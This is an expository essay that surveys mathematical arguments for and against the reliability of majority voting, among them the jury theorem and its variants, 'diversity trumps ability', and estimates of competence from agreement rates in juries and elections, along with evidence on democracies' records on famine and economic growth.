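Dietrich and Spiekermann still assume that votes are independent on each fixed question, but they weaken the competence premise to allow for misleading questions. They first show that a majority can be unreliable even when each voter is right most of the time. Suppose each voter has a 99 percent chance of being right on half of all questions, the easy ones, and a 49 percent chance on the other half, the difficult ones. A single voter is then right 74 percent of the time overall. The majority in an electorate of 10,000 is practically certain to be right on the easy questions but has only a 2.3 percent chance on the difficult ones, so it is right about 51 percent of the time, much less often than a single voter.

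To exclude such cases, they require a *tendency to competence*: questions on which voters are right 60 percent of the time must be at least as common as questions on which they are right 40 percent of the time, and likewise for every other such pair, such as 51 and 49. Under this condition, they prove that larger groups are right more often than smaller ones. But as groups grow, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of questions on which voters are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time, so it need not approach 1.

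One of their examples shows how modest the gain from adding voters can be. Voters are always right on 10 percent of questions, right 80 percent of the time on 20 percent, and right 60 percent of the time on 35 percent. On the rest they do worse than chance. They are right 40 percent of the time on 20 percent of questions, right 20 percent of the time on 10 percent, and never right on the last 5 percent. Overall, a single voter is right 57 percent of the time and a huge electorate about 65 percent. On the 35 percent of questions where voters do worse than chance, the huge electorate is almost certain to be wrong, and adding more voters makes a correct result less likely.

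In this version of the theorem, education and public debate matter because they can turn difficult questions into easy ones, which is the only way to make an already large electorate more reliable. If 51 percent competence were enough for near-certainty, there would be little point in making voters better informed.

This theorem is much more believable than Condorcet's, but it does not solve the problem of validation. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in their survey of jury theorems that we don't need to know exactly how competent voters are, only that certain inequalities hold. But citizens already disagree about one such inequality, whether voters are more or less than 50 percent likely to be right. To show that easy questions are at least as common as difficult ones, someone has to sort real questions into the two groups. A person who believes that voters everywhere care too little about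 foreigners will put most trade questions in the difficult group, and someone who believes that governments should put their own citizens first will disagree.

### Correlated voters and social networks

Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large electorate can still be almost certain to be right when voters' errors are correlated, provided that the average correlation between them shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

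A rough calculation shows why the average correlation matters so much. If it equals r, the vote share of n people varies by chance about as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. For 10,000 voters with a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 99 independent people. If the vote share roughly follows a bell curve, the majority of the 10,000 would be right about 58 percent of the time at 51 percent competence, compared with 97.7 percent if they voted independently. At the same correlation, even ten million voters would be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones.

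Pivato shows that the average correlation between voters' errors shrinks as the population grows if voters' errors are correlated only with those of people they know, and the typical number of acquaintances grows more slowly than the population. The average also shrinks in some networks where a few people have enormous numbers of contacts, and in electorates that deliberate by repeatedly averaging their opinions with their neighbours', as long as nobody has too much influence.

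These conditions fit what people learn from their own lives, such as how steel prices affect orders at the local factory, but they don't fit national news very well, because one false report can mislead millions of people who have never met, however large the electorate. Pivato relaxes the assumption that voters are independent but still assumes that they lean towards the right answer.

In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) model a campaign among voters who start out knowing nothing. There are also a few leaders who never change their minds, for example three who favour the right option and two who favour the wrong one. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults another voter or a leader and adopts either that person's view or, in some versions, the opposite one. After many steps, everybody votes.

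They prove that if individual voters end up right more than half the time, the majority of a finite electorate is more likely to be right than a voter picked at random. But the majority can be less accurate than if the voters had never talked to each other. If each voter copied one of the five leaders at random, each would independently be right 60 percent of the time, and a majority of several thousand would hardly ever be wrong. When voters also copy each other, their errors become correlated and much of this advantage disappears.

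In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, accuracy is lower in networks dominated by a few highly connected people and higher in networks where most contacts are local. This need not conflict with Pivato's theorem, which tolerates highly connected individuals, because the theorem describes what happens as a population grows without limit, and an electorate of realistic size can be far from that. In very large electorates, Braha and de Aguiar find that even a little persistent contrarianism lowers the accuracy of both individuals and majorities to 50 percent.

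Nobody in this model gives anyone a reason, so it represents imitation rather than deliberation. The voters' accuracy also comes entirely from the leaders. If three of the five leaders favoured the wrong option, the same process would make voters more likely to be wrong than right.

### How likely is the theorem's conclusion?

Romaniega Sancho asks what we should expect of majorities if we have no evidence about voters' competence. Each voter's competence is treated as an unknown number, drawn from a distribution with an average of one half so as to favour neither competence nor incompetence. The probability that a majority of independent voters becomes certain to be right as the electorate grows is then zero. This holds even if a fixed share of voters always know the answer, because an average of one half means that others are worse than chance and offset them.

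The probability jumps to 1 if the average of the distribution is slightly above one half, but the majority is almost sure to be wrong if the average is slightly below. Romaniega Sancho concludes that we need strong evidence of voters' competence before applying the theorem.

That conclusion is sensible, but the figure of zero depends heavily on how one represents ignorance. The calculation draws each voter's competence separately, which guarantees that the average over a large electorate will be close to one half. Such precise knowledge of the average is hard to square with knowing nothing about the voters. Suppose instead that all voters share the same competence, and that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. As Romaniega Sancho notes, the conclusion of the theorem then has a probability of one half. This assumption seems closer to the real dispute between optimists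 and pessimists about how good voters are in general. Both results follow from assumptions about competence rather than from facts about an electorate.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page's 2004 theorem is about people who improve on each other's ideas. A problem has a set of possible solutions, each with a certain value, and one of them is best. Each person starts from some solution and looks for better ones until they get stuck. In a group, when one member gets stuck, another takes over from that point, and the group stops when nobody can find an improvement.

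Landemore (2009), in *Democratic Reason*, lists four conditions:

1. The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution.
2. Everyone is reasonably good at solving it.
3. People get stuck in different places, so that the best solution is the only one at which they would all be stuck.
4. The population is large, and the group drawn from it has more than a handful of members.

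Under these conditions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best individual problem solvers, a result known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

For example, suppose a bridge has four possible designs, A, B, C and D, worth 100, 90, 80 and 70 points. Ann can improve C or D into A but gets stuck at B. Bob can improve B into A but gets stuck at C and D. If each is equally likely to start from any of the four, Ann averages 97.5 points and Bob 87.5. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 97.5, because they get stuck at the same design, while Ann and Bob together always reach A.

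In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. In the proof, the group of top performers is drawn from such a large population that it consists entirely of copies of the single best problem solver. The group therefore does no better than that one solver, who sometimes gets stuck, by the first condition. A large enough random group includes every type of person, and so by the third condition it never gets stuck short of the best solution. Thompson therefore regarded the theorem as little more than a restatement of its assumptions. She also found that it needs an extra assumption, that no two solutions have the same value, because otherwise group members can pass the problem back and forth between tied solutions forever.

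The gap is easy to fill, and the theorem could be true even if it is obvious. The comparison is a more serious problem, because beating ten copies of one expert is no great achievement and nobody proposes to govern that way. A real council of experts might include an economist, an engineer and a former union official, who would get stuck at different points.

Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which the top performers were not identical, and random groups still did slightly better. Thompson attributed this to randomness, which often helps computer programs search. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that choosing people at random is just one way to get a varied group, and that the variety explains the success. Hong and Page had assigned values to solutions at random, so a good solution could sit right next to a terrible one. Also in 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and several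 colleagues tested problems in which similar solutions had more similar values. Groups of top performers could then beat the random groups, because their skill carried over from one part of the problem to another. Diversity therefore helps most on problems where past success is a poor guide to who will do well next.

Landemore uses the theorem to argue that the many are smarter than the few. Her main illustration is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury begins eleven to one for conviction. One juror grew up in a slum and knows that people do not use a switchblade the way the prosecution claims. The jurors also infer from marks on a key witness's nose that she wears glasses and probably wasn't wearing them when she saw the crime. None of them could have reached the final verdict alone. Landemore thinks that democratic debate can work the same way and that including more people generally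 brings in more ways of thinking. If so, no group of experts can claim the right to rule because it knows best.

Extending the argument to a whole country raises two problems. First, once a group contains both Ann and Bob, adding a million more people doesn't improve the bridge. Second, the theorem gives a good reason to include people who think differently, such as the slum-raised juror, but it doesn't show that everybody must take part.

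The other, more serious problem is that everyone in the model agrees on which of two solutions is better as soon as they see both. The bridge-builders can take turns only because they all prefer A to B. Suppose somebody proposes exempting car-parts factories from the steel tariff. A factory owner sees an improvement, while a steelworker sees a loophole that will take away half the mill's customers. They rank the solutions differently, whereas people in the model only get stuck at different points on the way to the same best solution. The theorem works best where people share a goal and need help reaching it, and on those questions we have the least need for a standard of which answers are right.

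For voting, Landemore relies on a different result of Page's. When a group averages its members' estimates of a quantity, the squared error of that average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the tariff will save 5,000 jobs, and three people predict 3,000, 4,000 and 11,000, for an average of 6,000. Working in thousands, the members' average squared error is 13.67 and the variance is 12.67, which leaves a squared error of 1 for the group. Spread-out estimates help because their errors partly cancel.

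This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any group and any estimates, however bad. Somebody who predicts a million jobs increases the variance, but also the average error. Anyone can calculate the variance from the estimates alone, but calculating the average error requires knowing the true figure.

Landemore also hopes that people who look at different things will tend to make opposite mistakes. Suppose candidates are good or bad on the economy and good or bad on social policy, all four combinations are equally common, and a candidate is fit for office if good on at least one. A voter who looks only at the economy judges correctly three times out of four, and so does a voter who looks only at social policy, but they are never wrong about the same candidate. Landemore acknowledges that opposite mistakes are harder to achieve as the electorate grows, since the number of things to look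 at is limited. If ten million voters use five criteria between them, most will share their criterion, and their mistakes, with millions of others.

### Systematic error

A third argument for the wisdom of majorities, the "miracle of aggregation", requires only a few voters to be informed. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 voters know the right answer and the other 9,800 vote as if they were tossing coins. The random votes roughly cancel out and the 200 informed votes usually decide the result, so the majority is right about 97.8 percent of the time. But if the uninformed voters pick the right option 48 percent of the time instead of 50, the majority is right less than 3 percent of the time.

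Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, made a similar argument against Landemore in 2014. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, Brennan argues that systematic error defeats all three a priori defences of democracy (those that don't depend on evidence about real voters). Mistakes that lean in the same direction don't cancel out, so there is no miracle of aggregation. If they push average competence below one half, the jury theorem implies that a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. And citizens who "share the same incorrect model of the world" lack the diversity that Hong and Page require.

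Brennan is right that the theorems cannot rule this out. But a systematic error doesn't always change the outcome. If 500 voters knew the answer instead of 200, and the rest were still right only 48 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 89 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised theorem also allows voters to be systematically wrong on some questions, provided they are right on enough others. So Brennan needs evidence about how large the errors are and how many questions they affect, which usually comes from surveys of what people believe about economics.

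Landemore accepts that majority rule amplifies shared prejudices. But she thinks this can lead to disaster only if voters are both badly informed and very alike in their thinking, which she considers unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent. Her hope is reasonable, but it rests on a claim about actual societies that no theorem supports.

Even if a theorem's conditions held, it might not settle whether experts should rule. Brennan and Kling observe that ideal experts would know which issues the public judges better, and would defer to it on those. An ideal public would defer to experts on the rest. The two systems would then perform equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on how real publics and real experts behave. Kling suspects that it depends mainly on which group is more overconfident.

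### Can deliberation make the conditions true?

The theorems all show that majorities will be reliable if voters meet certain conditions. John Dryzek and Christian List suggested in 2003 that the role of deliberation is to bring those conditions about. Voters who are not competent enough when a campaign begins might become so by talking to each other.

The old objection that discussion destroys independence matters less than it seems. Suppose three councillors have each read a different report on the tariff, and each report is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. If they vote without talking, each following their own report, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If they share their reports first and each votes for what most of the reports recommend, their votes are perfectly correlated, but the majority is still right 64.8 percent of the time because each councillor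 has already combined the evidence. If two of them instead defer to the most confident speaker, the council is right only 60 percent of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry conjectures that deliberation usually improves competence because it gives each person more sources to draw on. It adds that deliberation can go wrong when people share misleading evidence, follow bad leaders, or agree with whoever spoke first.

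Williams objects that under Dryzek and List's proposal, we can't know whether the votes were good enough without first knowing whether the discussion was. He illustrates the difficulty with what he calls Trojan horses, self-interested proposals that their backers present as demands of justice. A steel company might campaign for the tariff in the name of forgotten towns while planning to spend the extra profit on its shareholders. A good debate would expose this, but a bad one would spread the company's argument to people who had not heard it before. If the argument is still popular after a year of debate, we can't tell just from the fact that people debated it whether the argument is sound or the public has been deceived.

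The example is a little too pessimistic. Journalists could find the company's spending plans, and most people would agree that these were relevant. But a selfish motive doesn't make an argument wrong. The towns may deserve help even if the company doesn't care about them, and no journalist can check whether they deserve it.

### Judging the votes instead of the decision

Williams makes the same objection to any attempt to judge an election by the quality of the votes and arguments that went into it. Defenders of the jury theorem usually claim only that voters are slightly better than chance, since a stronger claim would be harder to defend. But then a small drop in competence can make the majority likely to be wrong. Among 10,000 independent voters, a campaign that turned two in every hundred from right to wrong could lower competence from 51 to 49 percent and make the majority almost certainly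 mistaken. To rule this out, we would have to measure the quality of the votes with extreme precision, which is hard without already knowing the right answers.

Defenders could reply that voters may be much more reliable than the theorem requires. If 60 percent of them would have been right after an honest campaign, lies that misled two in a hundred would hardly matter. This is true, but we don't know whether the figure is 60 or 51, and at 51 the same lies could make the majority wrong.

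The main example is again the Brexit referendum. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) defend majority voting as a way of tracking the truth, and end with the Brexit and Trump campaigns as examples of how it can fail. In Britain, the official Leave campaign suggested spending the country's EU membership fee on the National Health Service. Williams notes that the campaign inflated the fee and ignored EU investment in Britain and the benefits of trading without border checks. He agrees that if most experts call a claim misleading, and polls show that many voters believed it, we have a reason to doubt the result, though not a conclusive one.

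How many votes the lies changed is a separate question from whether those changed votes made the result worse. Leave won with about 52 percent, so the lies would not have altered the outcome if they moved one voter in a hundred from Remain to Leave, but would have if they moved three. Pollsters can try to estimate the number of changed votes without knowing whether Britain ought to have left, but whether those votes made the result worse depends entirely on that. Williams's objection is convincing on the second question, but he overstates the difficulty of the first.

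It isn't even clear what the voters were judging. The ballot asked whether the United Kingdom "should" remain in the European Union or leave it. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking people which option they prefer is different from asking which would be better, or better for the United Kingdom. If voters answered different questions, they had no single right answer to aim at, and no single number measures how competent they were.

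Some of the theorems' conditions are easier to investigate. Researchers don't need to know which option was right to find out whether voters got most of their information from a few broadcasters or party leaders. If they did, a majority of millions is weaker evidence than its size suggests. But finding that voters thought for themselves would not show that they were right.

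## Estimating reliability from how often people agree

Researchers can sometimes estimate how often people are right, without knowing any of the right answers, from how often they agree. A yes-or-no question has only one right answer, so two people who are usually right will usually agree, while two people who are guessing will agree only about half the time. If this method worked for voters, researchers could use it to estimate how often voters are right about political questions, even though there is no agreed set of right answers to check them against.

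### Three judges, two solutions

Suppose several judges answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Judge i is right with probability pᵢ, whichever answer is the right one, and the judges err independently. Judges i and j agree when they are both right or both wrong, so the rate a at which they agree is

a = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Doubling this, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1) = 2a − 1.

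A judge's D is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the judge is right. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin, and −1 for one who is always wrong. How often two judges agree gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to find either judge's D. Three judges form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknowns.

For example, suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 68 percent of the questions, and judge 3 agrees with each of them on 62 percent. Then D₁D₂ = 0.36, while D₁D₃ and D₂D₃ are both 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.36, so D₁ is either 0.6 or −0.6. If D₁ is 0.6, then D₂ is 0.6 and D₃ is 0.4, and the judges are right 80, 80 and 70 percent of the time. If D₁ is −0.6, then D₂ is −0.6 and D₃ is −0.4, and the judges are right 20, 20 and 30 percent of the time.

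Asking more questions would not help us choose between the two solutions, because they fit any data equally well. If we swap the right and wrong answers to every question and replace each judge's accuracy p with 1 − p, every possible set of answers from the judges remains exactly as probable. Since each pair's product is positive, we can tell that the three judges are either all better than chance or all worse. If we learned that one was better than chance, we would know that all three were, but we would have to learn it from something other than their answers.

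### Juries in France and America

The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson applied similar reasoning to real verdicts in 1837. As Solomon (1983) explains in *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts*, Poisson knew how often French juries convicted under two different rules, but not which jurors agreed with each other. From 1825 to 1830, seven of the twelve jurors were enough to convict, and juries convicted about 61 percent of defendants. In 1831 the law began to require eight, and the rate fell to about 54 percent. The size of the drop depends on how often juries split seven to five, which in turn depends on how much jurors tended to agree.

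Poisson looked for two numbers that would reproduce these rates, the share of defendants who were guilty and the probability that a juror judged correctly. He found that 64 percent guilty and 75 percent correct would do it. But 36 percent guilty and 25 percent correct would do just as well. Under the seven-vote rule, the first pair implies that about 1 percent of the people convicted were innocent, and the second that about 99 percent were. (Solomon quotes higher error rates from Poisson himself, 6 percent of convictions and 18 percent of acquittals, which these two averages do not reproduce.)

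Poisson knew of the second solution and thought it mattered for the French Revolution. He expected more than half of defendants to be guilty in a peaceful society, but the share might have been much lower during the Revolution. The tribunals' high conviction rate was therefore no evidence that they were fair, because courts that mostly convicted innocent people could have produced the same rate. Poisson chose between the solutions based on what he knew about the two periods, not on anything in the verdicts.

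Laplace had earlier assumed that every juror was right at least half the time. He treated all accuracies from 50 to 100 percent as equally likely, and guilt as no more likely than innocence. Under these assumptions, a conviction by seven votes to five has about a 2 in 7 chance of being wrong, and a unanimous one has a 1 in 8,192 chance. Laplace calculated these figures without using data from any trials.

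In the 1970s, Solomon and Alan Gelfand adapted Poisson's model to American juries. Most of these juries had to be unanimous, so their verdicts didn't show any earlier disagreement, but the legal researchers Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had published the first ballots from 225 trials. On the first ballot, all twelve jurors voted to convict in 43 of the trials and to acquit in 26, and they split evenly in 10. Gelfand and Solomon estimated that 69 percent of the defendants were guilty and that a juror's first vote was right 88 percent of the time. Using a further model of how juries get from the first ballot to a verdict, they estimated that about 2 percent of convicted people were innocent.

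They searched only among values above one half because Solomon found it "difficult to believe" that the true values were lower in American society. Most people would agree, but values of 31 percent guilty and 12 percent accurate would fit the 225 ballots equally well.

Solomon explains that "guilty" in these models means "convictable" on the evidence, because nobody can observe who really committed the crime. This definition makes it more plausible that jurors err independently, since they no longer count as sharing an error when the same evidence misleads them all. But it also allows a jury to be "right" when it convicts an innocent person.

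### A test without an answer key

Anthropologists often ask people about a culture that they don't know well themselves, and so can't mark the answers. Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, worked out how to estimate both the answers and each person's competence in this situation. In their model, a person either knows the answer or guesses, and D is the probability of knowing it. When people guess "yes" and "no" equally often, the agreement between two of them follows the same formula as for the three judges. (If everyone tends to say "yes" when unsure, they will agree more often than their knowledge explains, and the formula needs a correction.)

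Once researchers have estimated everyone's competence, they can reconstruct the answer key with a weighted vote, in which a person who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A person who is right 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, compared with 0.85 for one who is right 70 percent of the time. A few well-informed people can therefore outvote a larger number of badly informed ones.

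The method works well on suitable questions. In simulations with ten people and fifty questions, the average estimates were within 0.02 of the true values of D. Batchelder and Romney also describe a trial in which 41 undergraduates took a 40-question true-or-false test of general knowledge. The calculation did not use the answer key, but the method reconstructed it accurately, and its estimates of the students' competence correlated strongly with their real scores.

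By the method's own estimates, these students were right roughly three-quarters of the time, so researchers could safely assume that they did better than chance. Batchelder and Romney prove that without such an assumption, researchers can recover the answer key only "up to a complete reversal". They recommend choosing the version in which most people do better than chance. If the test had consisted of trick questions that fool most students, this advice would have produced a key with most answers reversed.

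This method ranks people without anyone having to mark their answers, but the ranking depends on which solution is correct. In the example with three judges, judge 3 is the worst of the three if the judges are better than chance and the best if they are worse. An epistocrat who hoped to use the method to find out which citizens deserve extra votes would therefore need to know which solution is correct.

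The method also assumes that one answer key applies to everybody. This is often harmless for an anthropologist, because the right answer is whatever people in the culture believe. If nearly everyone in a village says that cold water causes fevers, their agreement is good evidence of what the villagers believe but poor evidence of what causes fevers.

### What an outside check adds in court

Judges' opinions provide another way to study juries. Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 American trials in the 1950s how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 80 percent of cases, excluding hung juries. A later study of 290 trials, from 2000 and 2001, found agreement in 77 percent. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because both judges and juries convict most defendants. If each had convicted at its usual rate but picked the defendants at random,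 they would still have agreed 62 percent of the time.

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer 2006) used these figures to estimate how often the juries were right. Two raters are not enough to solve the equations, so the simplest version also assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate. Agreement of 80 percent then gives (2p − 1)² = 0.6, so p, the share of cases each gets right, is about 89 percent. For the later study, the estimate is 87 percent. As before, accuracies of 11 and 13 percent would fit the agreement rates equally well.

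Spencer thinks even the higher solutions probably overstate how reliable juries are, partly because judge and jury hear the same evidence. Suppose each follows the evidence 89 percent of the time, but the evidence points to the wrong verdict in one trial out of ten. They will still agree in about 80 percent of trials, but each will be right in only 81 percent. A more detailed model, which also uses how strong the judges and jurors thought the evidence was, suggests that about 10 percent of the convictions in the later study were wrongful. The 290 trials came from four places that the researchers did not choose to be representative, so the estimate does not extend to American courts in general.

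DNA tests occasionally give courts an outside check, and have exposed mistaken convictions, even in death-penalty cases. Spencer points out that we rarely learn the truth this way, and that it is hard to generalise from those cases to ordinary trials. A count of exonerations also leaves out undiscovered wrongful convictions and guilty people who went free. Exonerations therefore prove that juries make mistakes, but a simple count of them does not give the error rate for all trials.

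But even a small, unrepresentative set of checks can rule out the lower solution. If juries were right only 13 percent of the time, most convicted people would be innocent, and DNA tests would clear most of those whose cases they could settle. A few dozen tests that mostly confirmed the convictions would rule this out, which we could not do from agreement between judges and juries alone, however many trials we studied.

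Economists can likewise check whether steel prices rose in the year after a tariff, but no test comparable to DNA testing could show whether the tariff was fair.

### What the size of a majority tells us

Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, apply this kind of reasoning to elections. They reverse the jury theorem, which predicts the result from voters' competence, and infer competence from the result. In a large electorate of independent voters, chance hardly affects the vote shares, so if 60 percent vote for the tariff, the average probability of voting for it must have been close to 60 percent. Average competence was therefore about 60 percent if the tariff is right and about 40 percent if it is wrong.

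With more than two options, the result is less informative. If four options receive 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent of the vote, average competence is 40 percent if the winner is right. Otherwise it could be 30 or 15 percent, depending on which losing option is right.

A series of votes doesn't help either. The three judges had the same competence on every question, so there were only two solutions for the whole list. Voters' competence can change from one issue to the next, and Goodin and Estlund infer that it does, because elections are won by different margins. Each referendum then has its own two solutions, so ten referendums have 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong results, all consistent with the vote counts.

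The approach is more useful for detecting that voters were not independent. Goodin and Estlund's example is the US Senate's 1964 vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam. They give the vote as 98 to 2, but it was 88 to 2, still a majority of nearly 98 percent. They find it hard to believe that senators are right 98 percent of the time on a question like this, or only 2 percent of the time. They think it more likely that the senators all relied on Johnson's own false account of events.

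This suspicion is reasonable, but a lopsided vote does not prove dependence, because some questions are so easy that 98 percent of people would get them right on their own. A closer vote does not prove independence either. If 60 percent of voters follow one newspaper and 40 percent follow another, the vote will split 60 to 40 even though it reflects only two separate judgements.

### How shared loyalties can look like accuracy

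Suppose three voters support the same party, which has taken a position on each of many proposals. Two of them follow the party 80 percent of the time and the third 70 percent of the time, each deviating independently of the others. They will agree with each other on 68, 62 and 62 percent of the proposals, the same rates as the three judges. But the figures of 80, 80 and 70 percent now measure loyalty instead of accuracy. If the party is right about half of the proposals, so is each voter.

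Batchelder and Romney's method would reconstruct the party's programme here and treat it as the answer key. Their check on whether the model fits would not reveal the mistake, because it tests for signs of more than one key, and these voters share a single key. A researcher who knew the programme would notice the match but still could not tell how often the voters were right, because a party that was right 90 percent of the time would produce the same pattern of agreement.

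Shared interests can have the same effect. In another of Goodin and Estlund's examples, an electorate that is 90 percent white and 10 percent black votes 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. It is much more likely that the voters divided by race than that they were 90 percent accurate. Goodin and Estlund suggest looking at the results district by district to find out.

District results could show that the vote followed race, but not which side was wrong. If the proposal was to keep black children out of the better schools, the 10 percent who voted against it were right, and they may have judged it well. Likewise, if mill towns vote for the tariff and car-parts towns vote against it, people may be voting for their own jobs, or they may know more about what the tariff would do where they live.

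### Should we presume that voters are competent?

Goodin and Estlund consider choosing between the two solutions by a principle of charity, which says we should presume that our fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong unless we have a special reason to think otherwise. Philosophers have used similar principles to explain why we can usually believe what other people tell us. Someone who accepts the principle would find it very hard to believe that voters are right only 30 percent of the time, and so would trust a majority of 70 percent. But it is almost as easy to believe that voters are right 49.9 percent of the time as 50.1 percent, so the same person should be much less confident in a majority of 50.1 percent.

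Goodin and Estlund count this as an advantage over the ordinary jury theorem, under which a 51 percent majority in a very large electorate is almost as certain to be right as a 70 percent majority. Most people would agree that a landslide should count for more than a narrow win. But Goodin and Estlund leave open whether we should adopt the principle. In 1993, Estlund doubted that comparing people's answers could make up for the lack of an answer key.

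The first of Williams's two objections, which he also makes about campaign lies, is that the method is too imprecise. Vote counts may show that some voters followed opinion leaders or their own interests, but not whether enough did to make the decision wrong. The 98 percent majority is easy to question, but most real elections are much closer, and it is hard to tell from a close result how many voters judged for themselves.

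The second objection is to presuming that people are competent. Williams argues that we would not presume this of ordinary people in computer science, mechanical engineering or advanced mathematics, so we should not presume it in politics either. The comparison is a little unfair, since the principle requires only that people do better than a coin toss. But Williams is right that those who claim voters are competent have to show it. We trust strangers' directions to the station partly because such directions have usually got us there, and voters' moral judgements have no such track record.

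The presumption is also very close to what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an optimist thinks that voters' average competence on trade is between 45 and 65 percent, and a pessimist thinks it is between 35 and 55 percent. If 60 percent of a large electorate votes for the tariff, average competence is about 60 percent if the tariff is the right answer and about 40 percent if it is the wrong one. The optimist has to conclude that the majority was right, because she rules out 40 percent, and the pessimist that it was wrong, because he rules out 60. They reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the vote count, the mathematics and the independence of the voters.

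## The record of democracies on aims nearly everyone shares

People who disagree about tariffs can still agree that a government has failed if it lets its citizens starve. One response to the lack of an agreed set of right answers is to judge democracies only by standards that nearly everyone accepts. Researchers can count famines, wars and infant deaths without deciding what a country owes towns hurt by imports. Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, points out that once people share an aim, how to achieve it is a question of fact. Even someone who doubts that there are any moral truths can accept that some policies cause famines.

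### Estlund's list of disasters

Estlund proposes judging governments by six "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He chose disasters that should be avoided on every reasonable view of politics, and that are so serious that failing to prevent one would outweigh success on many smaller matters. He also wanted a list short enough to study but varied enough to provide some evidence about other issues. The list excludes wars of self-defence and the collapse of regimes that were worse than what followed. It also omits some terrible things, including apartheid, which Estlund leaves out because a government's record on genocide may be enough to indicate how it would handle other gross injustices.

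Estlund conjectures that a well-run democracy would do far better than chance at avoiding these disasters, and he takes this as support for thinking it would do at least somewhat better than chance in general. He compares this to how we treat a scientific theory. If its predictions come true where we can check them, we are more willing to believe what it implies where we can't. He leaves it to empirical research to determine whether real democracies have a good record.

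A good record on avoiding disasters could support democracy without being evidence about ordinary decisions. Suppose a government makes 100 decisions. Ten could lead to disaster and count for 20 points each, and the other 90 count for one point each. If the government gets nine of the ten right but only 36 of the other 90, it earns 216 points out of 290, or 74 percent. We would expect 50 percent from flipping a coin, so the government does much better than chance overall, even though it does worse than chance on schools, taxes and tariffs. To conclude anything about tariffs from the record on disasters, we need Estlund's further inference from disasters to everything else.

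A good record of avoiding disasters can be a matter of luck, like Gerlsbeck's improvements on the status quo. If 19 out of every 20 available policies would avoid a famine, a government that chose among them at random would avoid famine 95 percent of the time. Researchers compare democracies with other real governments, and a democracy could easily do better than a dictatorship without doing better than random choice.

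### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known claim of this kind, that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule. India has had serious droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale. In China, the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people, while local officials reported harvests that did not exist and the government kept the policies that had caused the disaster.

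Sen attributes the difference to information and incentives. The government learns from newspapers that people are starving, and the next election gives it a reason to act. Relief is usually affordable, because a famine seldom threatens more than 5 or 10 percent of the population. But the victims are therefore too few to win an election by themselves. If everybody voted selfishly, a government could let them die and stay in office, so Sen's explanation requires other voters to care about them.

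Critics of the claim that functioning democracies don't have famines have pointed to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected governments. A defender could reply that these crises were much smaller than China's, or that neither country was yet a functioning democracy. The second reply risks making the claim impossible to disprove, since any country that had a famine could be said not to be a functioning democracy.

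Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer defended a weaker version in 2009. They argued that any government, democratic or not, may find it politically rational to ignore a famine that affects few people, but that fewer people should die in democracies. Data on famine deaths supported their argument. This version is more believable than the claim that democracies never have famines. But there have been so few large famines since 1945, and so many of them happened during wars or under communist governments, that the effect of elections is hard to separate from everything else.

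### Economic growth

Economists have much more data on growth, since every country has an income every year. Slow growth isn't one of Estlund's disasters, but almost everybody prefers rising incomes to falling ones.

The most influential study, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 percent in the long run. The working-paper version (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2014) uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It counts a country as democratic only if several sources agree, so that an error in one index is not mistaken for a real change. The data include 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it.

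Simply comparing incomes before and after each change of regime would be misleading, because countries tend to become democratic after several years of falling income. A recession may bring down a dictator, and the economy might then have recovered under any government. The study's main model therefore predicts a country's income each year from its income in earlier years. It also accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and for events that affect the whole world in a given year. The estimated effect of democracy is the difference in income between democracies and other countries that remains after these adjustments.

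The 20 percent is calculated from an estimate of a small immediate effect, which builds up as one year's income feeds into the next. In round numbers, if democracy directly added 0.8 percent to income each year and 96 percent of any gain carried over to the following year, the total gain would approach 0.8 / (1 − 0.96), or 20 percent. If only 92 percent carried over, it would approach 10 percent. Researchers who disagree slightly about how long gains last can therefore disagree a lot about the long-run effect.

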